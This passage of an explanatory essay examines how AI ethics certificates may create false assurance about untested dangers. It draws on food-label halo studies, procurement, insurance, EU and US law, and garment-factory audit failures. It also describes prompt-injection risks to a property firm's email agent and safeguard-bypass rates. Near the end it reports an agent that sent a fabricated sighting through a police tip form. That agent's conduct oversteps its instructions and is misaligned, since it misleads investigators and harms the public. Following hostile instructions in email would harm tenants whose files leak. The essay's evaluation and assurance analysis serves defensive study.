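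Fair trade is a better parallel to an ethics certificate because it concerns how a company treats people. In *The “Fair Trade” Effect* (Schuldt, Muller and Schwarz, 2012), participants rated the calories in chocolate from an invented company. According to the University of Michigan's *Consumers mistake fair-trade foods for lower-calorie*, some participants read that the company paid cocoa farmers 50% more than the standard market price. They gave an average rating of 4.30 out of 7, compared with 4.76 from the others (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence because the study had only 56 participants.

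The second study, reported in ConfectioneryNews' *Ethical claims create health halos, study suggests* (2012), told 192 students that a chocolate company treated its workers either well, with excellent wages and health care, or badly. Students with strong ethical views about food judged the good employer's chocolate to be lower in calories than the bad employer's. Part of that gap may have come from students raising their calorie estimates for the bad employer's chocolate rather than lowering them for the good employer's.

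### Replications and a review of 25 studies

The cookie result has held up in repeat tests with the same kind of food. *The calories underestimation of “organic” food* (Besson, Lalot and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with 151 psychology students and then with 269 people from the general population. Participants all received the same 160-calorie figure, and they again thought the organic cookies had fewer calories. The study also used reaction times to measure how closely people associated "organic" with good things and with low-calorie food. Neither association predicted how much the label influenced a person. This casts some doubt on the usual explanation that a warm feeling about organic food spreads to everything else about it.

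A preregistered experiment with other foods gave a different result. In *The Organic Halo Effect*, Besson, Durand and Zerhouni (2025) had 198 French adults rate 20 dishes, which were either all organic or all conventional. Overall, the organic label had no detectable effect on calorie ratings (0.05 points on a 7-point scale, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.27). It lowered ratings for rich dishes such as four-cheese pizza but raised them for light ones such as tomato soup. Participants also thought people could eat the conventional dishes more often, the opposite of the 2010 result. In an earlier study cited in the paper, a fair-trade label made an energy bar seem *higher* in calories.

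So a label can change people's beliefs about a quality it doesn't cover, but not always in the flattering direction. The broadest evidence comes from Palvarini, Stuckler and colleagues (2026), in *Does sustainability marketing make people think food is healthier?*. They reviewed 25 studies of environmental and ethical labels, leaving out those solely about organic food because people already associate "organic" with health. The studies measured 43 outcomes:

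| Effect of the label | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Food seemed healthier | 19 |
| Good labels helped and bad labels hurt | 4 |
| Food seemed less healthy | 1 |
| Little or no effect | 14 |
| Mixed results | 5 |

Palvarini and colleagues warn that journals are more likely to publish positive results, so the true effects may be smaller than those found in these studies. They also rated 22 of the 25 studies as having a moderate risk of bias.

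Labels affected general impressions more consistently than specific beliefs. They had a positive effect on half of the 30 general outcomes, such as healthiness, but on only 4 of the 13 nutrition outcomes. Six of those 13 were about calories, and the label clearly lowered estimates in two of them, one of which was the small chocolate study. If AI certificates work the same way, an ethics certificate could make an agent seem "safe" in general but have much less effect on how likely a buyer thinks it is to forward a tenant's file to a stranger. Asking buyers only about general safety would then exaggerate the problem.

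Labels also had a clear effect more often when they were shown alone. Of the 15 studies that showed only a label, 10 found a clear effect, compared with 3 of the 10 that included other information, such as a nutrition score.

Only three of the 43 outcomes concerned danger. In *This cookie will save the planet!* (Caso, Blasi and colleagues, 2023), 150 Italian adults compared two packs of cookies that were identical except for a label on one stating that the flour came from sustainable agriculture. They rated the labelled pack as slightly safer (5.85 compared with 5.63 on a 7-point scale). A sustainability label had no significant effect on perceived safety in an American study of 2,000 milk consumers, or on perceived health risk in a Chilean study of 611 adults. These results are weak grounds for predicting that an AI ethics certificate will make people feel safe from a cyberattack.

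The spread might also be stronger for AI, because companies use "trustworthy", "responsible" and "safe" for both fairness and severe dangers, whereas few people think that paying cocoa farmers well has anything to do with calories. A buyer who takes a "responsible AI" seal to cover hacking may have misunderstood the seal's scope rather than generalised from one quality to another.

### What happened when researchers explained the labels

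*Halo Effect and Source Credibility in the Evaluation of Food Products* (Lanero, Vázquez and Sahelices-Pinto, 2021) tested whether an explanation helps people understand labels. Of 412 business students in Spain, 202 heard a 15-minute talk on organic farming, certification and the different kinds of label. Two weeks later, these students and the 210 who had not heard the talk rated what two official EU logos on a banana meant.

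The first logo certifies organic production. The second, the protected geographical indication (PGI) logo, certifies that a product comes from a particular region and owes its quality to it. The PGI logo does not certify environmental benefits, but students who found it more credible also tended to believe that the banana was more environmentally friendly. Lanero and colleagues describe the reasoning as "if it is certified by a third party, it is good".

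Students who had heard the talk associated the organic logo more strongly with environmental qualities than those who had not (3.58 out of 5, compared with 3.19) and found it more credible (3.72 compared with 3.22). But the talk did not significantly change students' mistaken association of the PGI logo with environmental qualities, which it should have corrected. The link between credibility and green beliefs was also about as strong with the talk as without it.

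Students who had heard the talk gave PGI bananas lower ratings for taste and health, 2.85 compared with 3.10. It is hard to say whether this was a correction, since the PGI logo is supposed to indicate quality.

Lanero and colleagues conclude that informing people does little to reduce the halo effect, but their experiment can't fully support this. Nobody rated a banana without a logo, so it doesn't show how much the PGI logo increased belief that the bananas were green. The link with credibility may partly reflect a habit of giving everything high marks. A talk two weeks earlier is also a weak reminder, whereas a sentence on the certificate listing what nobody tested would reach readers as they make up their minds. Lanero and colleagues propose something similar, a label that shows in which respects a product is and isn't sustainable.

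### How beliefs about an AI carry over between tasks

The best evidence about AI concerns accuracy rather than danger. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 American adults used what looked like a single AI assistant for three tasks, in random order. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

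Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer. Before each task and after every round, they estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the AI's next answer would be right.

People's estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was about 3 points higher, or 4.3 points in a simpler analysis. Some of this could reflect personality, because optimists give high estimates for every task, though the main analysis partly allows for such differences. The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next estimate when the researchers left people's stated beliefs out of the model, so experience with one task probably did change expectations of the next.

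Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict, since the participants didn't know that the researchers had set the accuracy for each task separately, and someone who has watched an assistant fail at grammar has some reason to doubt its travel plans. As with certificates, it is hard to know how much carry-over is reasonable.

In the same experiment, participants who expected the AI to be more accurate were more likely to let it answer. After each answer, they changed their estimates of its accuracy by only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. A buyer who starts out overconfident in an agent might therefore need many bad experiences before she takes back its permissions.

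Suppose, for illustration, that trust spreads from privacy to hostile email at the same rate. A certificate that raised the office manager's confidence about privacy by 20 points would then raise her confidence that the agent can handle a hostile message by 6 points, say from 60% to 66%. If the certificate had a likelihood ratio of 1.25, it would justify 65%, so only one point would be false assurance. With a ratio of 1, it would justify no increase, so all six points would be false assurance.

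De Almeida and colleagues' experiments also hint that a label can improve people's impressions beyond what an audit could establish. Their label raised scores on a scale of affective trust that included the statement that the hiring system "cares about my well-being", though a panel of experts can't have found that software cares about anyone. But some participants may have taken the statement to mean that the designers had applicants' interests in mind, which is a fair inference from an ethics label.

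### An experiment on untested dangers

None of these experiments asked people how likely an AI is to help with a cyberattack or misuse a mailbox. A direct test would need to assign people at random to three groups and give them all the same description of an AI agent for a property firm. The first group would see no certificate and no mention that one was missing. The second would see a certificate for fairness, privacy and transparency. The third would see the same certificate with a short list of what nobody had tested, such as resistance to hostile instructions, misuse of tools and help with cyberattacks.

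Participants would first decide whether the agent may read email, draft replies, send them without approval, or change tenants' records. They would estimate the chance of particular failures within a year only afterward, because questions about hostile email would alert them to the danger and could change the permissions they grant. A small payment could make the decision more realistic. Participants would earn some money for the work each permission saves and lose more if a simulated data leak occurred.

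The questions about danger should be specific, because general and specific beliefs behaved so differently in the food studies. One could ask how likely the agent is to forward a tenant's file to a stranger, and another how likely the underlying model is to help a user break into a network. Participants should also rate fairness and privacy. If the certificate doesn't change even those ratings, participants probably ignored it, and the experiment can't show much about whether trust spreads.

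At the end, participants would say what they think the auditors examined. Those who feel safer have misread the certificate if they believe the auditors tested hostile email; if they know the auditors didn't, they are either inferring something about the vendor or showing a halo effect. The researchers could help separate these last two explanations by asking beforehand how much each participant cares about fairness and privacy, much as Schuldt and Schwarz measured environmental views.

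A list of untested dangers could frighten people in the third group who had never thought of them, and the group might then trust the agent less than people who saw no certificate. That would be a reaction to the list rather than a correction of the certificate's effect. A fourth group, given the list but no certificate, would show how much the list alone affects trust.

### How many participants it would need

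The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here, d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For d = 0.2, the formula with unrounded values gives about 393 people per group, or 1,179 for three groups.

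A difference of 0.2 is a sensible target. The large British experiment found that a label raised general trust by about three quarters of a standard deviation. If between a quarter and a third of that spread to an untested danger, the effect would be between 0.19 and 0.25. Smaller effects quickly become expensive to find:

| Difference to detect, in standard deviations | People per group | Total for three groups |
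|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99 | 297 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 1,179 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 4,710 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 9,612 |

The last row is plausible. *A meta-analysis of the real-world impact of sustainability labeling on consumer choices* covers 49 studies of people's actual choices. The average effect of a label was 0.31 standard deviations online but only 0.07 offline, before correction for publication bias. The effect on permissions could easily be smaller than the effect on stated beliefs.

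Comparing the second and third groups may also take more people than comparing the first two. If the certificate raises confidence by 0.2 and the list removes half of that, detecting the remaining difference of 0.1 requires 1,570 people per group. A study with 393 per group would probably fail to detect it, and a careless reader might then conclude that such lists don't work. The researchers would also need to recruit extra people to allow for exclusions. Biswas and colleagues discarded 53 of their 293 submissions, and at that rate, getting 1,179 usable responses would require about 1,440 participants.

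Even a clear rise in confidence would not prove false assurance, because some of the rise may be justified. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is 5 points. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 would justify about that much of a rise for someone starting at 60%. The researchers should therefore test whether the rise exceeds 5 points, not just zero. If the true rise were 10 points, this stricter test would again need about 393 people per group.

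### Why professional buyers need a separate sample

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of online panels. Professional buyers may react differently, though it isn't obvious in which direction. They can ask for the scope statement, and they usually also have prices, references and security reports to consider. The food studies suggest that a label's effects are less consistent when people see it alongside other information. A buyer may also have to justify her decision to a manager, which could lead her to read more carefully or just to want a certificate on file.

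Researchers also cannot assume that expertise protects people. In Besson and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the organic label influenced regular readers of nutrition information more than other participants when they judged rich dishes, though an earlier study in a shopping mall had found the reverse. In Biswas and colleagues' study, participants with higher AI literacy had higher expectations of the AI's accuracy before they had seen it do anything.

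A mixed sample wouldn't show whether software buyers and the public react differently to the certificate. If 40 of the 1,179 participants happened to buy software for a living, each group would include about 13 of them, far too few to analyse, and their answers would hardly affect the overall average. Even with a separate sample of buyers, showing a difference between buyers and the public takes more people than finding an effect in either one. If the certificate's effect differed by 0.2 standard deviations between them, the researchers would need about 785 people per group in each sample.

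Few researchers could recruit that many procurement staff, but with 99 per group they could still reliably detect an effect of 0.4. They could also have each buyer assess several invented vendors, only some of them certified. This would provide more data per person but might make the study's purpose obvious. In either case, buyers should receive the documents they would get at work, including the full certificate and its scope statement, because they seldom make decisions based only on a seal and a paragraph of praise.

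## Where buyers and regulators rely on certificates

Purchasing departments usually check for certificates in a long vendor questionnaire, where answering "yes" to a question about them lets the vendor skip a page of others. Months later, someone connects the vendor's agent to a mailbox because "it passed procurement". Regulators can do something similar when a law treats a company that follows a standard as having met a legal duty. The standard may be suitable for that duty but irrelevant to a later decision.

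### Finding the decisions that rest on a certificate

A company can find which of its decisions rely on a certificate by searching its own documents for the certificate's name. The likely places are supplier questionnaires, scoring sheets for tenders, contract templates, insurance applications and internal rules on connecting new software. To check whether a mention affects a decision, someone should ask what would change if the vendor lost its certificate.

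Otherwise, the company should write out the question that the decision is meant to settle, in words specific enough that a test or a document could settle it. "Is this vendor safe?" is too vague, because almost any certificate seems to help with it. For the property firm, the result might look like this:

| Decision | Question to settle | Value of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Put the vendor on the shortlist | Does it manage its AI in an orderly way? | Direct evidence |
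| Rely on the vendor to report incidents | Does it have a working procedure for this? | Direct evidence, if the scope includes the product |
| Let the agent read tenants' records | Can a stranger's email get a file out of it? | Very weak evidence |
| Let the agent send email without approval | How often does it write to the wrong person? | Very weak evidence |
| Keep the same permissions after a change of model | Does the new model behave as well as the old one? | Very weak evidence, though the auditors may have checked how the vendor manages such changes |

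The certificate is good evidence for the first two decisions. The office manager's mistake was relying on it for the third and fourth as well. This mistake is easier to make in a larger company, where different people often make these decisions. The person who grants access may know only that procurement approved the vendor, and the person in procurement may not know that the agent would get a mailbox.

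### Questionnaires and contracts

techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes three groups that use evidence from AI assurance, the general term for audits, tests and certificates. Investors require it before they put money into a company, insurers consider it when deciding on coverage, and procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts. techUK is a trade body for the technology industry and gives no figures, so this supports the claim that such uses exist but not any estimate of how common they are.

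Little evidence exists on how buyers interpret certificates. UK government research from 2024 found that buyers of AI assurance don't understand enough about the risks of AI, the rules that apply to them or the value of assurance, and gave this as one reason demand is too low. This lack of understanding probably also affects how buyers use the assurance they get, since someone who has never heard of hostile instructions in email won't notice that a scope statement leaves them out.

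Governments are also large buyers, and their procurement forms can influence those of other buyers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK government planned to include a self-assessment tool called AI Management Essentials in its procurement policy, partly to spread good practice in the private sector. The tool gives small companies a free baseline for managing AI. But a completed self-assessment is weaker evidence than a certificate because no third party has checked it. Like a certificate, it covers the organisation rather than the agent, so a department buying an agent still needs to find out what the agent does.

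A contract can make keeping a certificate a legal obligation, but that obligation often doesn't cover what the agent does. Suppose the property firm's contract requires the vendor to keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate throughout the term. The vendor breaches this requirement if it misses a follow-up audit, but not if the agent forwards a tenant's file to a stranger, because the certificate can remain valid after that. The firm would need other clauses for the agent's behaviour, such as a list of actions the agent may not take without approval, notice before the vendor changes the model, logs that the firm can inspect, and payment for losses from unauthorised actions. If the vendor refuses some of these, the office manager would learn more about its confidence in the agent from that refusal than from the certificate.

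### Insurance

An insurer can use evidence that is too weak for a single buyer. In the earlier example with 100 developers, 16 of the 46 certified ones were unsafe, or about 35%, compared with 24 of the other 54, or 44%. If each customer of an unsafe developer costs the insurer an average of $10,000 a year, and other customers cost it nothing, the insurer would expect to pay about $3,500 a year for a customer of a certified developer and $4,400 for a customer of an uncertified one. It could reasonably offer customers of certified developers a discount of about a fifth.

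The same certificate raised the office manager's belief that her vendor was safe only slightly, from 60% to 65%. The two results are consistent because an insurer spreads its mistakes over thousands of policies and can profit from a small difference between groups, while the office manager has one agent and one database. The discount does not mean that the insurer's experts found her agent safe.

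She should also read the policy's exclusions. An insurer worried about agents could give a discount for a certified vendor and still exclude losses that occur when an agent acts on a stranger's instructions.

Insurers could eventually estimate the likelihood ratio for specific losses, which nobody has done yet. They receive claims from customers of both certified and uncertified vendors, so they could compare the two groups once they had enough claims. This would work for leaked files and mistaken payments, but not for help with biological weapons, because the harm would be catastrophic before insurers had enough claims to make an estimate.

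### The EU's presumption of conformity

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers. The Act states its duties in fairly general terms, and a harmonised standard translates some of them into technical specifications. The European Commission requests the standard, the European standards bodies write it, and the Commission checks it. The presumption applies once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

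The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption moves the burden of proof to public authorities, who would have to rebut it by showing that the company does not comply. Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, and the presumption covers only those requirements. The presumption also depends on meeting the standard, so a certificate is useful evidence but does not create the presumption by itself.

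ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act. The European Commission says it helps organisations set up an AI management system, but that its goals and definitions don't match those of the quality management system the Act requires. For example, the Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights whatever the organisation's own aims are, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't define which risks are unacceptable. A company with the ISO certificate will have done much of the paperwork, but authorities don't have to presume that it complies with the Act.

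The Commission therefore asked for a separate standard, which became EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, aimed especially at Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the standards bodies adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on October 14.

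EN 18286 was the only such standard as of late October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. The standards bodies are still working on the others the Commission requested, which cover risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Resisting a hostile email is mostly a matter of robustness and cybersecurity. So a provider that meets EN 18286 gets the presumption of conformity for its procedures, but has to show by other means that its system withstands an attack. The drafts also have the gaps on agents described earlier.

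### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

"Compliant with the AI Act" can refer to different sets of rules. The rules for high-risk systems cover uses in which a failure could seriously harm people or their rights, such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rules for general-purpose models cover the underlying models, including those from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. The four severe dangers in the EU's code of practice, from weapons to loss of control, fall under the second set.

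The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, partly because the standards were late. It did so through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Rules | When they apply | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Since August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | None |
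| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | From December 2, 2027 | EN 18286, for quality management |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate | From August 2, 2028 | EN 18286, for quality management |

The European Commission hasn't requested a standard for general-purpose models. Instead, it points developers to the code of practice, which it compares to harmonised standards as a practical tool. But the European Parliament notes that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. A developer that follows the code has a good argument that it complies, but the authority doesn't have to presume that it does.

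No standard or certificate creates a presumption under the Act about a model's help with weapons or cyberattacks. A regulator who receives an EN 18286 certificate in a case about a model's dangerous capabilities should therefore treat it as irrelevant.

The property firm's agent probably falls outside the high-risk rules, since answering tenants' email is not among the listed uses. The office manager can't count on EU authorities to have looked into her question, even in 2027 or later. This agent largely lacks the binding safety rules that CDEI suggested alongside voluntary ethics certificates, a combination that seemed sensible earlier.

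### Colorado's lost protection

Some US state laws have rewarded companies for following a framework. The most important frameworks are ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards institute.

Colorado's 2024 AI act, the best-known example, required companies that used AI for important decisions about people to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. A company that found and fixed its own violation could defend itself by showing that it otherwise followed a recognised framework, and the act named NIST's and ISO/IEC 42001. This gave vendors a legal reason to get certified, but the defence concerned discrimination, so it would not have helped a company whose agent leaked a file or broke into a network.

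Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state over it on April 9 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On May 14, the governor signed a replacement, which *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes as narrower.

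The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from January 1, 2027 and relies mainly on notices, records and a right to human review. Its duties for developers and users of AI mention neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor NIST, and the heading of its enforcement section lists a right to cure violations but no defence for following a framework. A company that got certified to use the old defence should have a lawyer check what legal value, if any, the certificate now has in Colorado.

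The new act covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It would apply if the property firm's agent ranked applicants for a rental flat in Colorado, but probably not if the agent only sorted and drafted email, because the act exempts routine administrative work and customer-service triage.

Where the act does apply, it gives buyers more useful information than a certificate does. Developers must describe the system's intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations, including known risks and circumstances in which nobody should use it. They must also tell customers about updates likely to affect its output in ways that matter for its intended use. The office manager would have learned about a change of model without asking. But developers only have to list known risks, so one that never tested its agent with a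 hostile email would have nothing to report.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the act also voids contract clauses that would make one party cover another's liability for the other's own discriminatory use of such technology. A buyer therefore can't use a vendor's contract, any more than its certificate, to escape responsibility for her own discriminatory decisions.

### Texas and California

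The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It mostly forbids developing or using AI with certain intentions, such as discriminating unlawfully or encouraging people to harm themselves or commit crimes. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. The act doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001, but a company could argue that the standard qualifies.

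The Texas defence helps only against the state attorney general's claims under that act. It would not apply if a tenant whose data leaked sued under some other law. The defence also doesn't mean that the state considers a company's models safe. The act's ban depends on the developer's intention, so a model doesn't violate it merely by being able to help with a cyberattack. The company wouldn't need the defence in that case, and having it would not indicate how dangerous the model is.

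These laws reasonably encourage companies to look for problems by ensuring that finding one doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. But a vendor misleads buyers if it advertises this legal protection as a finding about its product. A certificate that gives the vendor a defence in court may do nothing to reduce the buyer's risk.

California has focused instead on who may assess AI, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026. CIO Dive reports that one sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI models and systems comply with state law, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. The state must certify the first of these verification organisations by January 1, 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney.

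McNerney, who wrote the first law, presents it as a way to assess AI's safety risks, so it is closer to dangerous capabilities than anything in the Colorado or Texas laws. Assessing those risks will be expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach alone used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. A certified verifier that depends on such gifts will need strong rules to stay independent. Buyers will also have to remember that "state-certified" describes the verifier and not the model, because the term may soon appear in advertisements for the model.

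### The UK's assessment of its auditors

How far buyers and regulators can rely on certificates depends largely on the quality of the auditors. The UK government examined this in September 2025, when its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan for the British market. DSIT counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It forecast over £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. Government research from the year before had put the potential at £6.53 billion, so neither forecast deserves much weight.

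The department was more cautious about quality. Bourne and Leader's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance* lists four problems the department found: unclear standards for good assurance, too few qualified people, poor access to information about the systems being examined, and too little joint research on new methods. Companies may withhold data to protect commercial secrets or security, or because they don't realise what auditors need. Auditors without this data can still examine policies and meeting minutes, which may be one reason certificates for procedures arrived before certificates for behaviour.

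ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) describes three ways DSIT considered to raise the quality of AI assurance. The government could have individual auditors certified or registered, as accountants are. It could certify particular processes, such as a bias audit or a performance test. Or the national accreditation body, UKAS, could accredit whole firms. Process certificates would make audits more consistent, but similar approvals for cybersecurity products had been so slow and costly that they put many firms off. Accreditation depends on technical standards, which are still few and limited in scope.

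The UK government chose to start with the people who audit AI, though it thought that even regulating their profession might be premature. In June 2026 a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, began a year's work on a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills auditors need, and an outline of the information they should receive. A certificate for AI auditors may follow. techUK observes that no professional body yet sets and upholds standards for AI auditing.

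Accreditation of ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers is more advanced. UKAS was developing this accreditation when the roadmap came out, and BSI has since obtained it. A buyer in Britain can therefore be more confident about who audits a management system than about who tests a model.

The American government took a similar view. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, concluded that voluntary certification could help people navigate the AI market if it was "sufficiently rigorous and independent". Better auditors would help to meet that condition, but they wouldn't widen the criteria. The clothing industry has suffered serious harm from both poor auditing and narrow criteria.

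### Ali Enterprises: a danger the auditors were supposed to check

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of them inside. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certification body RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a labour standard from the American organisation Social Accountability International. RINA had relied on a local firm for the inspection.

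SA8000 covers child labour, forced labour, pay, working hours, and health and safety, so the auditors had to examine fire precautions. A foreign buyer who concluded from the standard that someone had checked the exits would have read it correctly. The certificate was wrong about a danger that was in scope, in the sense used above for AI certificates.

RINA denied responsibility, maintaining that the factory had met the requirements when the inspectors visited and that arson had caused the fire. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of setting it. Inspectors also see a factory only on the days they visit, and a manager can lock a door after they leave.

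Arson explains how the fire began, but it doesn't excuse inadequate fire precautions, which exist to get people out however a fire begins. A door may have been locked after the inspection, but inspectors would have found barred windows hard to miss. CDEI warns that certifiers may approve organisations that don't comply, and may compete by asking less of applicants in a "race to the bottom". Its suggested remedies include good governance, a way for people to raise grievances, and removing certifiers that perform badly. These are the right remedies for Karachi, but accreditation alone was not enough there, because RINA was already accredited to certify factories under SA8000.

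### Rana Plaza: a danger the auditors called out of scope

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka in Bangladesh, collapsed on April 24, 2013, and killed more than 1,100 people. Its owner had added floors without proper permission. Cracks had appeared the day before, and an engineer had warned that the building was unsafe, but managers of the garment workshops inside told workers to come to work.

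The German testing company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of those workshops, Phantom Apparels, under the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a scheme run by European importers. The French company Bureau Veritas had audited another, New Wave Style, for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. Both were social audits, which cover matters such as working hours, wages, child labour and safety on the factory floor.

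The auditors argued that they had not been hired to test concrete or judge whether the building would stand. They were social auditors, not structural engineers, and relied on local authorities to approve buildings. In Canada, survivors and relatives sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas, but the courts dismissed the case, partly because the audits were limited in scope. The defence is strong as a description of the auditors' work. An auditor who counts overtime hours can't reasonably be liable for every danger on the premises.

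An auditor's defence that something was outside the scope of the audit is weaker if the report comments on it anyway. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a legal group in Berlin that supported a complaint against TÜV Rheinland, objected that the company's report had described the construction quality as good. A buyer who reads that has some excuse for believing that somebody competent checked the construction. Similarly, an AI auditor who writes that a product "appears secure" in a report on management procedures risks leading readers to believe that somebody competent checked its security.

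The office manager's certificate is more like the Rana Plaza audits than the Karachi audit. Her vendor's auditors may have done everything the standard required, and better-trained or more honest auditors would have issued the same certificate.

Before the disasters, a careful buyer could also have learned more from the documents for Rana Plaza than from those for Ali Enterprises. The Ali Enterprises documents would have wrongly reassured her, and only another visit to the factory could have revealed the error. At Rana Plaza, she could have seen from the scope that she had no evidence about the building and would need an engineer to assess it.

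Clothing brands and trade unions drew that conclusion within weeks, and in May 2013 they signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Under this legally binding agreement, engineers inspected factories for structural, fire and electrical dangers and published their findings. The social audits continued alongside these inspections, with much the same scope.

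## Getting the missing evidence on capabilities and agents

The office manager left a column on her sheet for the vendor's tests, but the vendor can fill in only part of it. The vendor probably didn't build the model its agent runs on, so it has no first-hand knowledge of what that model can do. It does know which tools the agent has. Her firm decides which mailbox and records to connect, so she has to supply those answers.

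| Evidence | Who should supply it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | The model's developer | The danger, the task, the number of attempts, and the result that would have caused alarm |
| Safeguard tests | The model's developer | How often testers got past the safeguards, and how hard they tried |
| Independent reports | Outside assessors, usually through the developer | The model version, what the assessors could see, and what the developer removed |
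| Tools and permissions | The vendor and the buyer | Everything the agent can read, change or send |
| Monitoring | The vendor | What the logs record, who reads them and how soon |
| Means of stopping the agent | The vendor and the buyer | Who can stop it, and how long that took when someone last tried |

A regulator judging a new model will care most about the first three rows, and the office manager about the last three. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent its *Response to Consultation* to an international body of financial regulators in July 2026. It argues that assessing a model can't establish whether a particular agent built on it is under proper control. Likewise, a vendor that has tried a thousand hostile emails on its agent has learned nothing about whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

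Small customers can't make OpenAI or Anthropic answer a questionnaire, but they rarely need to, because both companies publish test results with their new models. Customers can look up these results once their vendor has named the exact model and version.

### How a capability evaluation supports a conclusion

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. Failure is reassuring, so a reader has to ask why the model failed.

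Suppose a developer wants to show that its model wouldn't enable an amateur to break into a small company's network. Its case has four parts:

1. A threat scenario. An amateur with a few weeks to spare uses the model to get into the network and steal customers' files.
2. A task that stands in for the scenario. The model attacks a simulated network that has known weaknesses and nobody defending it.
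3. A threshold, set in advance. The developer will treat the model as dangerous if it gets the files even once in 300 attempts.
4. An argument from the result to the risk. The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one, and the testers gave the model better tools than an amateur would have, so a model that fails at this task would also fail at the real attack.

The argument fails if the task is harder than the real attack in some way. For example, a simulated network has no employees to trick into giving away a password over the phone, and the model might be very good at that. Testers with two weeks may also get less out of a model than attackers who have months to improve their instructions and add tools.

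A few failed attempts also prove little. After *n* independent attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. That is 10% after 30 attempts and 1% after 300. Even 1% may be too high, because someone who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A model that succeeds at the task might still fail in a real attack, because real networks have defenders. But the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability, and has to rely on its safeguards instead. The number of attempts matters here too. In the Gray Swan results described earlier, a single attempt got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against helping with biological weapons 2.9% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within about 24. Real attempts aren't independent, because the attacker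 learns from each failure and the developer can close the attacker's account.

### Evidence about the agent

The hostile email calls for another kind of test. The property firm's agent can forward files, but the office manager wants to know whether it will do so when a stranger tells it to. The vendor can test this by sending the agent 300 hostile messages. If it leaks no files, the formula above gives a leak rate below about 1%, provided that real attackers don't write cleverer messages than the testers did.

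The agent's permissions are easier to check than its behaviour, and the vendor should list what the agent may do rather than what it may not. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms in general. It landed on a page about an unsolved killing and sent the Philadelphia police a made-up sighting through their tip form. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached an investigator.

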